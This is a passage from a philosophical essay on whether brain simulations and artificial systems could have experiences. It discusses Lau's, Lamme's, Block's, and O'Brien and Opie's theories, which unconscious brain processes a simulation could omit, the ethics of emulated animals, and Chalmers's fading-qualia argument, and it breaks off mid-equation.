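Lau's version is less vulnerable to the objection because the pointer has to refer to something. If the discriminator misclassifies noise as a reliable signal, the person still has a sensory state, although nothing in the world corresponds to it. Michel calls this a conscious hallucination. If the pointer referred to an address where nothing was stored, the belief systems would presumably retrieve nothing, so the person would not seem to see anything in particular. A simulation would therefore need sensory processing as well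 as a discriminator.

A program that monitors itself is also easy to write. It could measure how much a light sensor's output varies in the dark, then label a new reading "real" if it is more than three standard deviations above the average dark reading. Lau's discriminator is named after a component of generative adversarial networks, AI systems in which one network produces images, for example, and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Few people would say that either the light-sensor program or the second network has experiences. This argument is similar to the small-network argument against workspace theory.

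Lau's theory requires more than a label, because the discriminator has to affect what the system believes. Michel describes a robot with colour sensors, a discriminator and a general, rational system for forming beliefs. If noise activated its red sensor, the robot might report that it knew there was nothing red nearby but still had an urge to believe there was. If red and blue produced nearly the same signals, it might say they looked the same to it, even after people told it the colours were different. Michel considers this robot "as good as any other guess" about what a conscious artificial system would be like. Lau asks critics who doubt that such a robot would have experience to suggest something more plausible. Two alternatives he finds unpromising are a piece of brain tissue in a dish and a simple network capable of global broadcast.

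This is a fair challenge to supporters of rival theories, but the best guess could still be wrong. The robot also seems conscious in large part because it has a general system for forming beliefs, and the theory does not specify how general such a system must be. A whole-brain simulation would have one anyway. If the light-sensor program were attached to a simulated visual cortex, the resulting system would have a monitor but no beliefs for it to influence, so it would not be conscious according to Lau's theory, as Michel presents it.

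## Could a simulation have experience without access to it?

A simulated visual cortex with no workspace and no monitor could not report, believe or plan anything. Workspace and higher-order theorists conclude that it would see nothing. Other researchers think that experience arises within the sensory areas, and that the rest of the brain only makes use of it. If they are right, such a simulation might experience a picture without having access to it. (Access here is the same thing as awareness.)

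### Signals that loop back

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme divides the brain's response to a picture into two phases. The first is the feedforward sweep, in which signals travel from the eyes through successive levels of the visual cortex towards the motor areas. Lamme writes in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006) that each level takes only about 10 milliseconds, so information about the picture reaches the whole brain within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Neurons respond selectively to colours, movements and even faces from their first impulses, and the brain starts to prepare possible movements. Lamme holds that none of this is conscious, however far the signals travel.

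In the second phase, higher areas send signals back to lower ones, and neurons within each area influence their neighbours. This recurrent processing lets areas that analyse different features exchange information, which helps group the parts of an object together. Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema had proposed in an earlier paper, *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, that a stimulus often needs recurrent processing to enter consciousness. Lamme's full theory goes further, holding that recurrent processing among the visual areas is enough for experience, and that when it extends into the frontal and parietal lobes, the person can also report the experience.

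There is some evidence that recurrent processing is necessary for consciousness. Masks interrupt later signals, which probably include feedback. A magnetic pulse over the back of the head about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears can also stop people from seeing it. Pulses over higher visual areas work best at earlier times, so the later pulse probably disrupts feedback from those areas. But a 2010 commentary, *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?*, argues that people may consciously perceive the gist of a scene from the feedforward sweep alone. Lamme himself leaves open whether feedback matters in its own right or only because it keeps higher areas active longer.

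It is much harder to show that recurrent processing is sufficient. Lamme describes an experiment by Supèr and colleagues in which monkeys reported whether they saw a figure in a textured background. Recurrent signals in the primary visual cortex accompanied these reports. The researchers then included more trials with no figure, which made the monkeys more cautious about reporting one. After this change, the recurrent signals also occurred when a monkey failed to report a figure that was there.

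In another experiment, Scholte and colleagues asked people to look out for white vowels in a stream of black and white letters. Squares sometimes appeared in the textured background around the letters. Half of the participants later said they had not seen any squares, a failure known as inattentional blindness. Yet recordings showed that the squares had caused recurrent processing among several visual areas in these participants' brains. People reported the squares only when the recurrent signals spread more widely, possibly into the frontal and parietal lobes.

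If the participants did not experience the squares, recurrent processing in the visual areas is not sufficient for experience. Lamme thinks they may have experienced the squares and then forgotten them. He argues that researchers have no consistent rule for deciding which behaviour counts as evidence of experience. When patients with blindsight point to an object, researchers treat the pointing as unconscious. But when patients with damage to the parietal lobe fail to look at or reach for objects on one side, researchers take this as evidence that the patients are not conscious of those objects.

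Lamme's solution is to give evidence from the brain as much weight as evidence from behaviour. Recurrent processing occurs when people report seeing something, but apparently not when a mask has hidden it. He therefore groups the unnoticed squares, which also evoke recurrent processing, with the things people see. The evidence does not require this grouping. When people report a square, the recurrent signals also spread beyond the visual areas, which presumably does not happen when a mask hides one. The unnoticed squares therefore resemble the seen ones in evoking recurrent processing and the masked ones in lacking this wider spread, and the brain recordings do not show which resemblance matters for experience.

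### Sperling's letters

The philosopher Ned Block also thinks that people experience more than they can access, a claim he calls overflow. His best-known evidence comes from an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for about 50 milliseconds. They could name only about four of the twelve letters, although they often said they had seen more. In another condition, a high, medium or low tone sounded just after the letters disappeared, to indicate whether people should name the letters in the top, middle or bottom row. They could now name about three of the four letters in that row.

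Since people didn't know in advance which row they would have to name, about three-quarters of the letters in every row, or nine of the twelve, must have been available when the tone sounded. If only four of the twelve letters had been available, people would have named an average of about 1.3 from the chosen row. The advantage of the tone shrank as Sperling delayed it, and had nearly disappeared when the delay reached one second.

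Block argues that people experienced the specific shapes of all or nearly all the letters, as they said they did, but could report only about four because no more could get into working memory.

Cohen and Dennett (2011), in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, suggest instead that before the tone, people were conscious of a few letters and of the presence of others that they could not identify. The brain had stored the identities of these others unconsciously, and the tone directed attention to some of them before they faded. On this account, the impression of a full display was accurate but contained much less detail than people thought.

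There is independent evidence that people overestimate the detail in what they see. When experimenters replaced all the text outside a reader's point of gaze with rows of the letter x, readers did not notice. De Gardelle and colleagues ran a version of Sperling's experiment in which some of the letters were meaningless shapes that resembled letters, and people still claimed to have seen only letters. Cohen and Dennett think attention spread thinly across a scene gives people a coarse impression of it. This impression is conscious, but people can also access it, since they can say there was more on the screen than they could name.

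These findings do not refute Block's claim. Someone might experience the shape of a false letter in detail but misclassify it, just as a proofreader can look straight at a misspelt word and miss the error. But the findings do give us less reason to trust people when they say they saw every letter.

A third explanation is that the tone changes what people experience. Phillips argued in 2011 that the tone may cause people to experience the letters in the chosen row in detail, even though it sounds after the letters have gone. This could happen because the brain takes time to produce an experience and can use information that arrives in the meantime. In 2013, Sergent and colleagues found that drawing attention to the place where a faint pattern had been, up to 400 milliseconds after it disappeared, made people more likely to report seeing it. But in a 2003 experiment by Landman and colleagues,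 a cue was still useful about a second and a half after a display of rectangles had disappeared. It seems unlikely that the brain would take that long to produce an experience of the rectangles, so unconscious storage or Block's explanation fits this result better.

Even if Block is right about the letters, the experiment shows only that people experience more than they access at one time, not that they experience things they could never access. The person could have named any of the letters if the tone had picked out its row. A simulated visual cortex with no other systems would be a much more extreme case, because nothing could ever give it access to the letters.

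### Experiments without reports

If the frontal lobes are needed only for reporting an experience, their activity should fall when people see things without reporting them. Frässle and colleagues tested this in 2014 with binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and the person sees first one and then the other. The two images moved in different directions and differed in brightness, so the researchers could tell which one a person was seeing from their eye movements and pupil size. When people pressed buttons to report each switch, activity in the frontal, parietal and occipital lobes changed with it. When they only watched, the frontal changes disappeared, but the parietal and occipital changes remained.

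Pitts and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with squares that appeared in the background of another task, much as in the inattentional blindness experiment. Once people knew about the squares, they saw them even when the squares were irrelevant to the task. But a late electrical response in the brain, which workspace theorists had treated as a sign of conscious access, appeared only when the squares were relevant.

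Other studies have found frontal activity without reports. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during binocular rivalry. The monkeys did not report what they saw, so the researchers inferred it from their eye movements, and found that they could also tell from the neurons which image the monkeys saw. Brain scans measure the combined activity of many neurons, so Frässle's study could have missed such a signal. The Cogitate Consortium also found some information in the prefrontal cortex about the images it showed participants, who did not have to report most of them.

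Much of the frontal activity in older studies probably came from reporting, but some information about what a person or monkey sees reaches the frontal lobes even without a report. It remains unclear whether that information contributes to the experience. Block points out that someone who has nothing to report may still notice the images and think about them, so removing the report does not remove access. None of these experiments shows what would happen to experience if information never left the visual areas.

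### An isolated colour area

Cohen and Dennett argue that no experiment could show that experience occurs without access. They imagine that surgeons disconnect a patient's colour-processing areas from all higher brain areas. The colour areas still respond to a red apple exactly as before, including any recurrent processing among them. The patient can recognise the apple, because the other visual areas are still connected, but says that it has no colour. If red used to make the patient tense, it no longer does, because an emotional reaction would also be a form of access.

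Lamme's theory implies that the patient, or at least part of the patient's brain, still experiences red. Cohen and Dennett ask what could count against this claim if the patient's sincere denial does not. They conclude that theories separating experience from all access are not scientific. Cohen and Dennett do not require a conscious person to be able to speak or move. They count a completely paralysed person who can attend to sounds and remember them as conscious.

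Cohen and Dennett also consider connecting the colour area to a device that would let it communicate. A loudspeaker alone would produce no reports of red, because nothing would select a thought or decide how to express it. A more sophisticated device might report red, but only because it had supplied the missing functions. They think this would make previously unconscious information conscious. Someone who agreed with Lamme would expect the same report but say the device had given access to an experience that already existed.

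This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to have demonstrated experience without access. It doesn't show that such experience is impossible, because a report cannot establish that the isolated area feels nothing either. Scientists often accept claims they cannot check directly if those claims follow from a theory that has succeeded elsewhere. But a theory of experience can be checked only in people who have access to their experiences, and in those people recurrent processing and access normally occur together.

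Some real patients are in a similar position to the imaginary one. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, discusses a patient with parietal lobe damage whose visual areas responded to unseen faces much as they did to seen ones. Most researchers look for an additional ingredient that makes such activity conscious. Block suggests they also consider whether the activity is already an experience and the ingredient only makes it accessible. The patient would then have experienced the faces without knowing it.

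Block also gives the everyday example of a person deep in conversation who suddenly notices a pneumatic drill and realises that it has been going for some time. Perhaps they heard it all along without the sound reaching the workspace. Block admits that this could be a false memory. The person may also have had some access to the sound but paid it little attention.

### Experience as a kind of representation

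Lamme thinks recurrent processing makes the difference between conscious and unconscious activity. In *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (1999), O'Brien and Opie propose a theory with no separate awareness mechanism. They distinguish process theories, in which a representation becomes conscious because of what the brain does with it, from vehicle theories, in which it is conscious because of the kind of physical state it is. Workspace theory is a process theory, since any representation can become conscious if the brain broadcasts it. O'Brien and Opie defend a vehicle theory in which every explicit representation in the brain is an experience.

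A representation is explicit if a separate physical state carries each item of information, as in a written telephone number. In a network of neurons, O'Brien and Opie identify explicit representations with stable patterns of activity, in which all the neurons fire at constant rates. When an input arrives, the firing rates change rapidly, and there is no definite pattern to represent anything until they settle. The stable pattern then represents one thing, and in their view that pattern is the experience. A network can settle many times a second, which is why experience seems continuous.

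The network also stores information in the strengths of its connections, but not explicitly, because the same connections contribute to every pattern it can produce. This information guides how the network settles without ever becoming a pattern itself. Unconscious processing can therefore do a great deal without explicit representations. O'Brien and Opie think a conventional symbolic computer can't work this way, because its stored symbols have to produce further explicit symbols before the information they imply can affect anything. In his 1998 doctoral thesis, *Consciousness*, Opie adds that experiences arise at many separate places in the brain, with no single system that makes them conscious.

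One clear example of an explicit representation that nobody experienced would refute this theory, so O'Brien and Opie must explain away much of the evidence for unconscious perception. In some experiments, people attend to sentences in one ear, while words played in the other ear influence how they interpret those sentences. O'Brien and Opie reply that people's attention probably wandered to the second ear, and cite later studies in which the effect disappeared when researchers controlled attention better. They note that the blindsight patient D.B. sometimes said that an X felt "jagged" and an O "smooth", which might have been enough to tell them apart. They also suggest that masked words affect people's choices only because the words occasionally become visible, and point out that the effects in one well-known study occurred within 10 milliseconds of the threshold for seeing the words.

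People can also learn to recognise letter strings that follow complicated rules without being able to state the rules. O'Brien and Opie argue that they do this by remembering pairs and triplets of letters, which they can report. If so, the experiment does not show that people unconsciously represented the rules.

Several of these criticisms are reasonable, and similar problems affect more recent studies of priming. But they show only that the evidence is weaker than its supporters thought, while the vehicle theory allows no exceptions. It is difficult to explain by occasional glimpses why arrows influence movement more as they become harder to see. O'Brien and Opie could say that the arrow's pattern never became stable. But the activity still carried enough definite information to favour the correct hand, so it is unclear why it wouldn't count as explicit. Velmans makes this kind of objection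 in a commentary on their article, arguing that unconscious representations can be well formed and have effects. O'Brien and Opie could instead say that people experienced the arrow but could not report it, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

Stability is also too common to be a convincing sign of experience. The simple population of neurons described earlier can stay at its low firing rate indefinitely without any input. O'Brien and Opie could say that this resting state represents nothing, but they would still have to accept that a network of a few neurons has an experience whenever it settles into a pattern that represents something. Wolters and Phaf (1999), in *Constructing consciousness*, accept that stable states may be necessary for consciousness but deny that they are sufficient.

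O'Brien and Opie deny that a digital simulation would have experiences, even though their vehicle theory requires neither a workspace nor a monitor. A computer simulating a neural network stores a list of numbers that describe how active each neuron is. They argue that this list is not a stable pattern of activity, just as a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. By their definition, a real pattern consists of physically connected parts, each with a continuously varying property such as a firing rate. They also cite the fact that simulations run much more slowly than real networks. This evidence is weak, because a faster computer could match the speed of a real network while representing the neurons in the same way. But their main objection does not depend on speed, and their definition might allow experience in an artificial network whose physical parts settled into a stable pattern.

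### A visual cortex on its own

Suppose a builder simulates only the visual areas of the patient who sometimes recognised the World Trade Center, with all the connections among them. The simulation is shown the picture for 66 milliseconds and goes through the same states as those areas did on a successful trial. If recurrent processing is sufficient for experience, and simulated recurrent processing counts as recurrent processing, the simulation sees the towers. It would also see pictures that a person misses because their attention is elsewhere, as long as the pictures produce the same recurrent processing. A version with only feedforward connections would see nothing, even if it could tell the towers from other buildings just as well.

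Even if experience does not require access, the simulation may still not be conscious. Block distinguishes functionalism, which identifies experience with a role such as global availability, from a form of physicalism that identifies it with the biological state that fills that role in humans. If this physicalism is correct, a simulated visual cortex might lack experience because it lacks the right biology, which adding a workspace would not supply.

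These views also imply that subliminal processing could involve experience. If activity in the visual areas can be an experience on its own, the patient may have briefly experienced some of the 33-millisecond pictures they said they did not recognise. Lamme has less reason to accept this than Block or O'Brien and Opie, because he thinks that masks prevent the necessary recurrent processing. But the 2010 commentary cites studies that found recurrent processing in the visual cortex for objects made invisible by methods other than masking. Lamme would have to say that people experienced those objects too, or that experience requires something more than recurrent processing.

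A simulation of the whole brain would leave the same uncertainty. If asked about a picture shown for 33 milliseconds, it would sincerely answer that it saw nothing, because the systems producing the answer would have no information about any experience in its visual areas. The simulated visual cortex could not answer at all, so its silence would not show whether it saw the towers.

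## Which unconscious processes could a simulation leave out?

A simulation of a whole human brain would have to represent about 86 billion neurons, and much of what they do is unconscious. A builder interested only in experience might be able to leave out a lot of this activity, depending on what each unconscious process contributes to experience.

An unconscious process might be a constituent of an experience, which means that it helps make up the experience, although nobody is conscious of it by itself. It might enable experience by keeping the brain in a condition in which experiences can occur, without being part of any of them. Or it might supply content by helping to determine what a person experiences. In a cinema, light makes up the picture on the screen, the electricity supply enables the picture, and the film supplies its content. The picture would look the same if the cinema switched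 to a generator or replaced the film with a digital file of the same frames, but without light there would be no picture.

Similarly, a builder could replace an enabler or a supplier with anything that affected the rest of the simulation in the same way. Replacing a constituent would be riskier, because the substitute might have the right effects without being something an experience can consist of.

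### Core and total realisers

In 1981, the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker drew a related distinction between the core realiser and the total realiser of a mental state. Functionalists define a state such as pain by its causal role. Injury typically causes pain, and pain causes distress and attempts to escape. The core realiser of pain is the brain state that plays this role in humans. It can play the role only in a brain whose other parts connect it to injury and distress. The total realiser is the core realiser together with everything about the surrounding system that lets it play the role. If scientists kept the relevant neurons alive and firing in a dish, they would have the core realiser but, according to functionalists, no pain.

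Block (2005), in *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, applies a similar distinction to experience. The total neural correlate of an experience is sufficient for it. The core is the part that distinguishes it from other experiences, and the rest is enabling conditions. Block's example is seeing motion. The visual cortex area MT/V5 is active when people see motion, and people who lose it on both sides of the brain can no longer see things move. A magnetic pulse to this area makes people see moving flashes. But when researchers also stimulated the primary visual cortex 5 to 45 milliseconds later, people saw mostly stationary flashes, probably because the second pulse interfered with feedback from MT/V5. Block concludes that the core is probably recurrent activity between MT/V5 and lower areas. He adds that nobody would expect this activity to produce an experience of motion if it were isolated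 from the rest of the brain.

A builder must keep more than the core of each experience, because copying only the cores would leave out whatever all experiences have in common. Suppose the same awareness mechanism makes us conscious of motion, colours and faces. It does not distinguish these experiences from one another, so it lies outside the core of each, even if it is a constituent of all of them.

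### The cerebellum and the brainstem

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain below the cortex, is best known for coordinating movement. It contains about 80% of the brain's neurons (69 billion of 86 billion), according to figures that Tononi and Koch cite in *Consciousness*. Yet patients who lose part or nearly all of it to a stroke or injury have slurred speech and an unsteady walk but do not complain of becoming less conscious.

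A few people are born without a cerebellum. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old woman whose scans showed no cerebellar tissue. She could not stand unassisted until she was 4, speak intelligibly until she was 6, or walk until she was 7. She never ran or jumped, and she did not go to school. As an adult, she had moderate problems with movement and mild mental impairment, but she was married and had a daughter. There is little reason to doubt that she was conscious, since she had come to hospital complaining of dizziness and nausea, though Yu and colleagues were not testing for consciousness.

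Other cases vary widely. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a man of 61 with severe cognitive impairment and a woman of 26 with mild impairment. Both had a small remnant of the cerebellum. *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* (Boyd, 2010) discusses H.C., who died in 1939 at 76. Nobody knew he lacked a cerebellum until a dissection revealed it by chance, and historians of the case still disagree about how well he could move. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* reports that data on the behaviour of living patients are scarce and inconsistent, partly because many people with the condition die early.

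Adults who survive without a cerebellum may be unusual, but one clear case is enough to show that a person can be conscious without one. It is harder to predict the effect of deleting the cerebellum from a simulation of a normal adult brain, because a brain that grows up without one may compensate in ways that a normal brain does not. Patients who lose theirs as adults are a better guide, and they remain conscious too. Their experiences may well change, since the cerebellum could contribute to how it feels to move. Deleting it from a simulation that would otherwise be conscious should therefore leave the simulation clumsy and perhaps dizzy, but still conscious. The number of neurons in a structure is evidently a poor guide to its importance for experience, which IIT attributes to how the neurons are connected.

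The brainstem is much smaller, but damage to a tiny part of it can end consciousness even if the cortex is intact. Fischer and colleagues (2016) compared 12 patients whose brainstem injuries had caused a coma with 24 whose injuries had not. Coma was associated with damage to a small region towards the back of the upper part of the pons, which is the middle section of the brainstem. Patients with damage towards the front of the pons may be almost completely paralysed but fully conscious.

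The usual explanation is that groups of neurons in the upper brainstem keep the thalamus and cortex awake. They help determine whether a person can see anything, but not whether the person sees a face or a building. If that is right, they are enablers, and a builder could replace them with a simpler program that sent the simulated cortex the same signals. A constant signal might be too crude, because alertness varies from moment to moment and, in the workspace models, affects whether a briefly shown picture reaches consciousness.

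Björn Merker argued in a 2007 article, *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, that the upper brainstem itself supports a basic form of consciousness. He described children born with almost no cortex who smile, laugh and show preferences for particular people and music. These reactions might be unconscious, so they don't establish that the children feel anything. But if Merker is right, part of the brainstem helps make up some experiences, and a simple signal generator couldn't adequately replace it.

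The brainstem also controls breathing, which enables experience only because a brain without oxygen dies. A computer program needs no oxygen, so its builder could leave out the breathing circuits. But if the simulation were meant to be able to feel out of breath, it would still need the signals that normally produce that feeling.

### Unconscious processes that supply content

In a drawing, a grey disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump. When the drawing is upside down, the disc looks like a dent. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below produce the same image, so the visual system must rely on an assumption about where the light comes from. In the nineteenth century, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz called processes of this kind unconscious inferences.

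Bayes's theorem gives a simple model of the inference. Suppose that bumps and dents are equally common, and that the visual system assigns a probability of 0.9 to light coming from above and 0.1 to light coming from below. For a disc that is lighter at the top,

*P*(bump) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

For the inverted disc, the probability of a bump is 0.1. If the visual system had no assumption about the light's direction, both probabilities would be 0.5 and it could not infer the shape from the shading. The figure of 0.9 is only an illustration, but the assumption is real, and experience can change it. In Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), people touched objects whose shapes were consistent with light from a different direction, and afterwards they judged the shapes of shaded images differently.

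People are aware of the result of this inference but not of making it, and the result persists even after someone explains the illusion. The inference therefore supplies some of the content of their experience. A simulation without it might still see the disc, but as flat, or as switching between a bump and a dent.

A builder could probably leave out any one unconscious process that supplies content to awareness and lose only a particular aspect of experience. The visual system also relies on such processes to separate objects from their backgrounds, judge distances and keep colours stable when the light changes. If the builder left them all out, the awareness mechanism would have little or nothing visual to make conscious.

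### Replacing an unconscious pathway

The builder could also replace the depth inference with something that produces the same results in another way. Suppose surgeons remove the circuits that infer depth from shading in a living person, whose capacity for experience is not in doubt, and replace them with a device that contains an enormous table. For every sequence of signals the circuits could have received, the table lists the signals they would have sent and when. The device sends these signals to the rest of the brain, and the person still says that the disc looks like a bump.

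Workspace theory implies that the experience is also unchanged, because the same information enters the workspace at the same time. Higher-order theories imply the same, as long as the surgeons have not removed the monitor or a perceptual state that it monitors. On both kinds of theory, the device can be an adequate substitute for the circuits because it supplies the same information.

On Lamme's theory, the answer depends on whether the replaced circuits were part of a recurrent loop. If they only sent signals forward, replacing them leaves the recurrent processing elsewhere in the visual cortex unchanged. If they were part of a loop, the device is now part of it too. The neurons around the device still receive the right feedback, but it is unclear whether a loop that runs partly through a table of stored answers should count as recurrent processing under Lamme's theory.

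O'Brien and Opie would have more reason to expect a loss. They hold that every stable pattern of activity that represents something is an experience, so if the circuits formed such patterns, they were never unconscious. Replacing them with a table that forms no such patterns would remove whatever they contributed to experience, although the person would not report any change. IIT allows for a similar loss if the circuits lay within the conscious part of the brain, because it ties experience to a system's internal causes and not to its outputs. In *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness*, Block describes what he calls the biological framework, which identifies consciousness with a biological state of the brain. On that view, the device could cause a loss only if the neurons it replaced were part of that state.

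The theories therefore disagree about whether the pathway only supplied input. Asking the person could not settle this, because the device ensures that the person gives the same answer in every case.

### What organisational invariance requires

Each silicon chip in Chalmers's thought experiments replaces one neuron and performs its local function, so the pattern of dependence among the neurons survives. The table instead reproduces the outputs of a whole pathway and has no counterparts for the neurons inside it. The altered brain is therefore not a functional isomorph of the original at the level of neurons, and organisational invariance does not guarantee that it has the same experiences. It might still be an isomorph at a coarser grain, where the entire pathway counts as one component. Chalmers accepts that a level coarser than neurons might be enough.

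A functional isomorph must have the same dispositions to behave as the original, including responses to stimuli that the original does not see. In the experiment by Zerweck and colleagues, hidden numbers changed the students' response times by about 11 milliseconds. An isomorph of one of the students would have to show the same effect, so it would need processes that respond to hidden numbers in the same way.

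It would be a mistake to infer that these processes are necessary for experience. Organisational invariance states only a sufficient condition. A simulation that lacked priming would not be an isomorph, and the principle has no implications for it either way. The woman without a cerebellum is not a functional isomorph of any of her four sisters, who are neurologically normal, but this is no reason to doubt that she has experiences. (Her sisters are not isomorphs of one another either.)

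If priming affects only the speed of a response, a simulation might lose it without any change in experience. But a builder could not simply delete subliminal processing, because largely the same neurons start to process a picture whether or not a person sees it. "Subliminal" describes what happens to a stimulus on a particular occasion, rather than a part of the visual cortex. The cerebellum and the breathing circuits are easier to leave out because they are separate structures.

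### Leaving out the awareness mechanism on purpose

Some builders would prefer a simulation that experienced nothing. Researchers might one day test drugs on whole brain emulations, which copy the function of an animal's nervous system in software. If the emulations could suffer, they would raise many of the same ethical problems as the animals they replaced. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that conscious emulations would probably also be vulnerable, a problem that has received less attention.

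In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. The bioethics site BioEdge quotes his basic rule, which is to assume that an emulation could have all the mental properties of the original and treat it accordingly. In an interview for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he asks whether pinching a simulated rat's tail would be as bad as pinching a real one's. He would accept evidence that an emulation was not conscious, such as internal electrical activity quite unlike the real animal's. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest a lack of consciousness, though Sandberg thinks this is closer to something worrying.

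Sandberg also suggests virtual painkillers, which would leave out the signals that correspond to pain. A more drastic precaution would be to keep those signals but leave out the awareness mechanism, so that nobody would feel them.

If workspace theory is correct, removing the workspace would be enough to make a simulated rat unconscious. The rat might still pull its tail away from a pinch, but it would not consciously feel it. But the builder would first have to know where the workspace was, and the Cogitate Consortium's results leave this uncertain. Deleting the prefrontal cortex would not make the rat unconscious if the workspace was mainly further back. The rat would also lose much of its flexible behaviour, which might be what the researchers wanted to study.

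Lau's theory seems to allow a more convenient design, replacing the discriminator with a direct connection from the sensory areas to the belief systems. The rat could still learn to avoid injuries and plan routes around danger. It would feel nothing according to Lau's theory, but it would feel pain according to workspace theory. A human emulation built this way might say that it was in pain, and its builders would have to be very confident in Lau's theory to continue.

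If recurrent processing is sufficient for experience, neither design would prevent it, because both leave the loops in the sensory areas intact. Experiments on people can't easily rule out that recurrent processing is sufficient, because people who report an experience also have access to it. Block (2008) points out in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* that to find out whether a sensory system has experiences without the machinery for access, researchers would already have to know whether that machinery is part of the basis of experience. Block argues that the best explanation of the evidence doesn't include the machinery in that basis.

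Surgery on monkeys offers a rough comparison with a simulation that lacks this machinery. In experiments that Block describes in *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, Nakamura and Mishkin removed frontal, parietal and superior temporal areas from one hemisphere, left its visual areas in place, and cut off visual signals to the other hemisphere. The monkeys stopped responding to visual stimuli, at least temporarily. But if the emotional system in the damaged hemisphere was intact, they moved their eyes and heads as if they were looking around, whereas monkeys without a primary visual cortex stare fixedly. Block suggests that the experience could remain more or less the same without the areas responsible for access. The movements are weak evidence for this, because an animal could move its eyes and head without experiencing anything. Still, they are a reason to hesitate before relying on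 the absence of a workspace to show that a simulation isn't conscious.

If experience survived the removal of access, suffering could be harder to detect. An animal in pain normally cries out, guards the injury and learns to avoid whatever caused it. A simulation that suffered without access to its suffering might do none of this, so its builders could wrongly conclude that it wasn't suffering.

Other views make the precaution unnecessary for a digital simulation. Tononi and Koch expect even a faithful simulation of a human brain to experience next to nothing, and O'Brien and Opie deny that digital simulations have experiences. Chalmers's position is less simple. His principle of organisational invariance would not apply to the altered rat, because the rat would no longer be a functional isomorph of a real one. His principle of structural coherence implies that the rat would have no experience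 if it had no awareness, but gives little reason to rule out experience if some awareness remained.

Virtual painkillers are a better choice when researchers do not need to study pain, because they remove the representation of pain and not just awareness of it. Workspace theory, Lamme's theory and Lau's theory all imply that a simulation feels no pain if nothing in it represents pain. Rosenthal's theory may be an exception, since a mistaken thought that one is in pain could be enough to make it seem so. The painkillers would have to act on the simulated brain and not only on signals from the simulated body, because people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. They would not prevent fear or improve the monotonous surroundings that Sandberg also lists among the ethical problems.

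A builder could also leave out an enabler, such as the brainstem signals that keep the cortex awake. The simulated cortex would then probably be in a coma-like state. Workspace theorists would not expect ignition in that state, so they would not expect experience either. Lamme would have some reason to agree, since the recurrent signals that Supèr and colleagues found in monkeys disappear under anaesthesia. Such a simulation would be useless for studying behaviour, but it might still show how a drug affected individual neurons. Its builders would have to check that its activity did not resemble dreaming, because a dreaming person can be immobile and unresponsive but have vivid experiences.

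## Would copying the brain's whole functional organisation be enough?

A copy of the brain's whole functional organisation would include the awareness mechanism, so it would be aware of whatever the original was aware of and would describe what it saw in the same words, but it might still experience nothing. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance implies, however, that a system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain would also have experiences. He defends the principle with two thought experiments about replacing neurons, which he offers in response to an older one that seems to support the opposite conclusion.

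### The population of China

Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, imagines a body that looks human but has a hollow head full of little men. Nerves from the sense organs turn on lights inside the head, and buttons control the muscles. A card on the wall shows the system's current state. Each man has one simple job, such as pressing a particular button and changing the card from G to M if a certain light comes on while the card shows G. With enough men, the system follows the same rules as a real person's mind, although no job requires much intelligence.

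Block then gives the jobs to the people of China, about a billion at the time. Two-way radios connect them to one another and to the body, and satellites display the system's current state in the sky. For an hour, the country has the functional organisation of a single mind. If somebody stamps on the body's foot, it cries out. Each person in the system has experiences, but Block thinks there is reason to doubt that the system as a whole has any. Philosophers call this the absent qualia argument, because qualia are the felt qualities of experience. If it is correct, functional organisation is not enough for experience.

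Block's system would be far too slow to hold a conversation, but he replies that speed should not matter, because we could meet intelligent beings so slow that we would notice them talking only in time-lapse films. A stronger objection is that his system does not copy the brain's organisation in much detail. A single card represents the state of the whole mind, and nothing corresponds to a particular neuron. A system with one person for each neuron would need about 86 billion people, roughly ten times the population of the world. But most people who doubt that Block's crowd has a mind of its own would probably also doubt that the larger crowd has one.

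Chalmers replies that it seems just as unlikely that a mass of neurons would produce experience, and yet it does. Block had already accepted that grey tissue is no more plausible than a crowd as a source of experience, but he argued that we know we have both brains and experiences, and we know nothing comparable about crowds. The crowd's cries can also be explained by the fact that somebody organised it to imitate a person. These points justify greater confidence about brains, but they do not show that the crowd has no experience, and the argument tends to end there, with each side relying on its intuitions. Block concludes that functionalists need to give an independent reason to believe their view, which Chalmers tries to do.

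### Fading qualia

Chalmers first supposes, with his opponents, that a silicon isomorph of him, called Robot, has no experience. He then imagines a series of systems between himself and Robot. In the first, a silicon chip replaces one neuron. The chip receives the electrical and chemical signals that the neuron would have received, and sends the signals it would have sent. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and communicate directly, without chemical signals. The replacements continue until no neurons are left. If other cells contribute to the brain's functional organisation, chips replace them too. Every system in the series is a functional isomorph of Chalmers and behaves as he would.

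Chalmers has rich experiences, and Robot by assumption has none, so experience must disappear somewhere along the series. If it disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron removes all of the person's experience, and putting the neuron back restores it. Someone could narrow the change down further, perhaps to a few molecules. Chalmers considers a sudden disappearance very unlikely, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump.

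There have been attempts to make a sudden disappearance more believable. In 2024, Sebastián and Martínez suggested that the vividness of experience, *H*, might obey an equation such as

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵,

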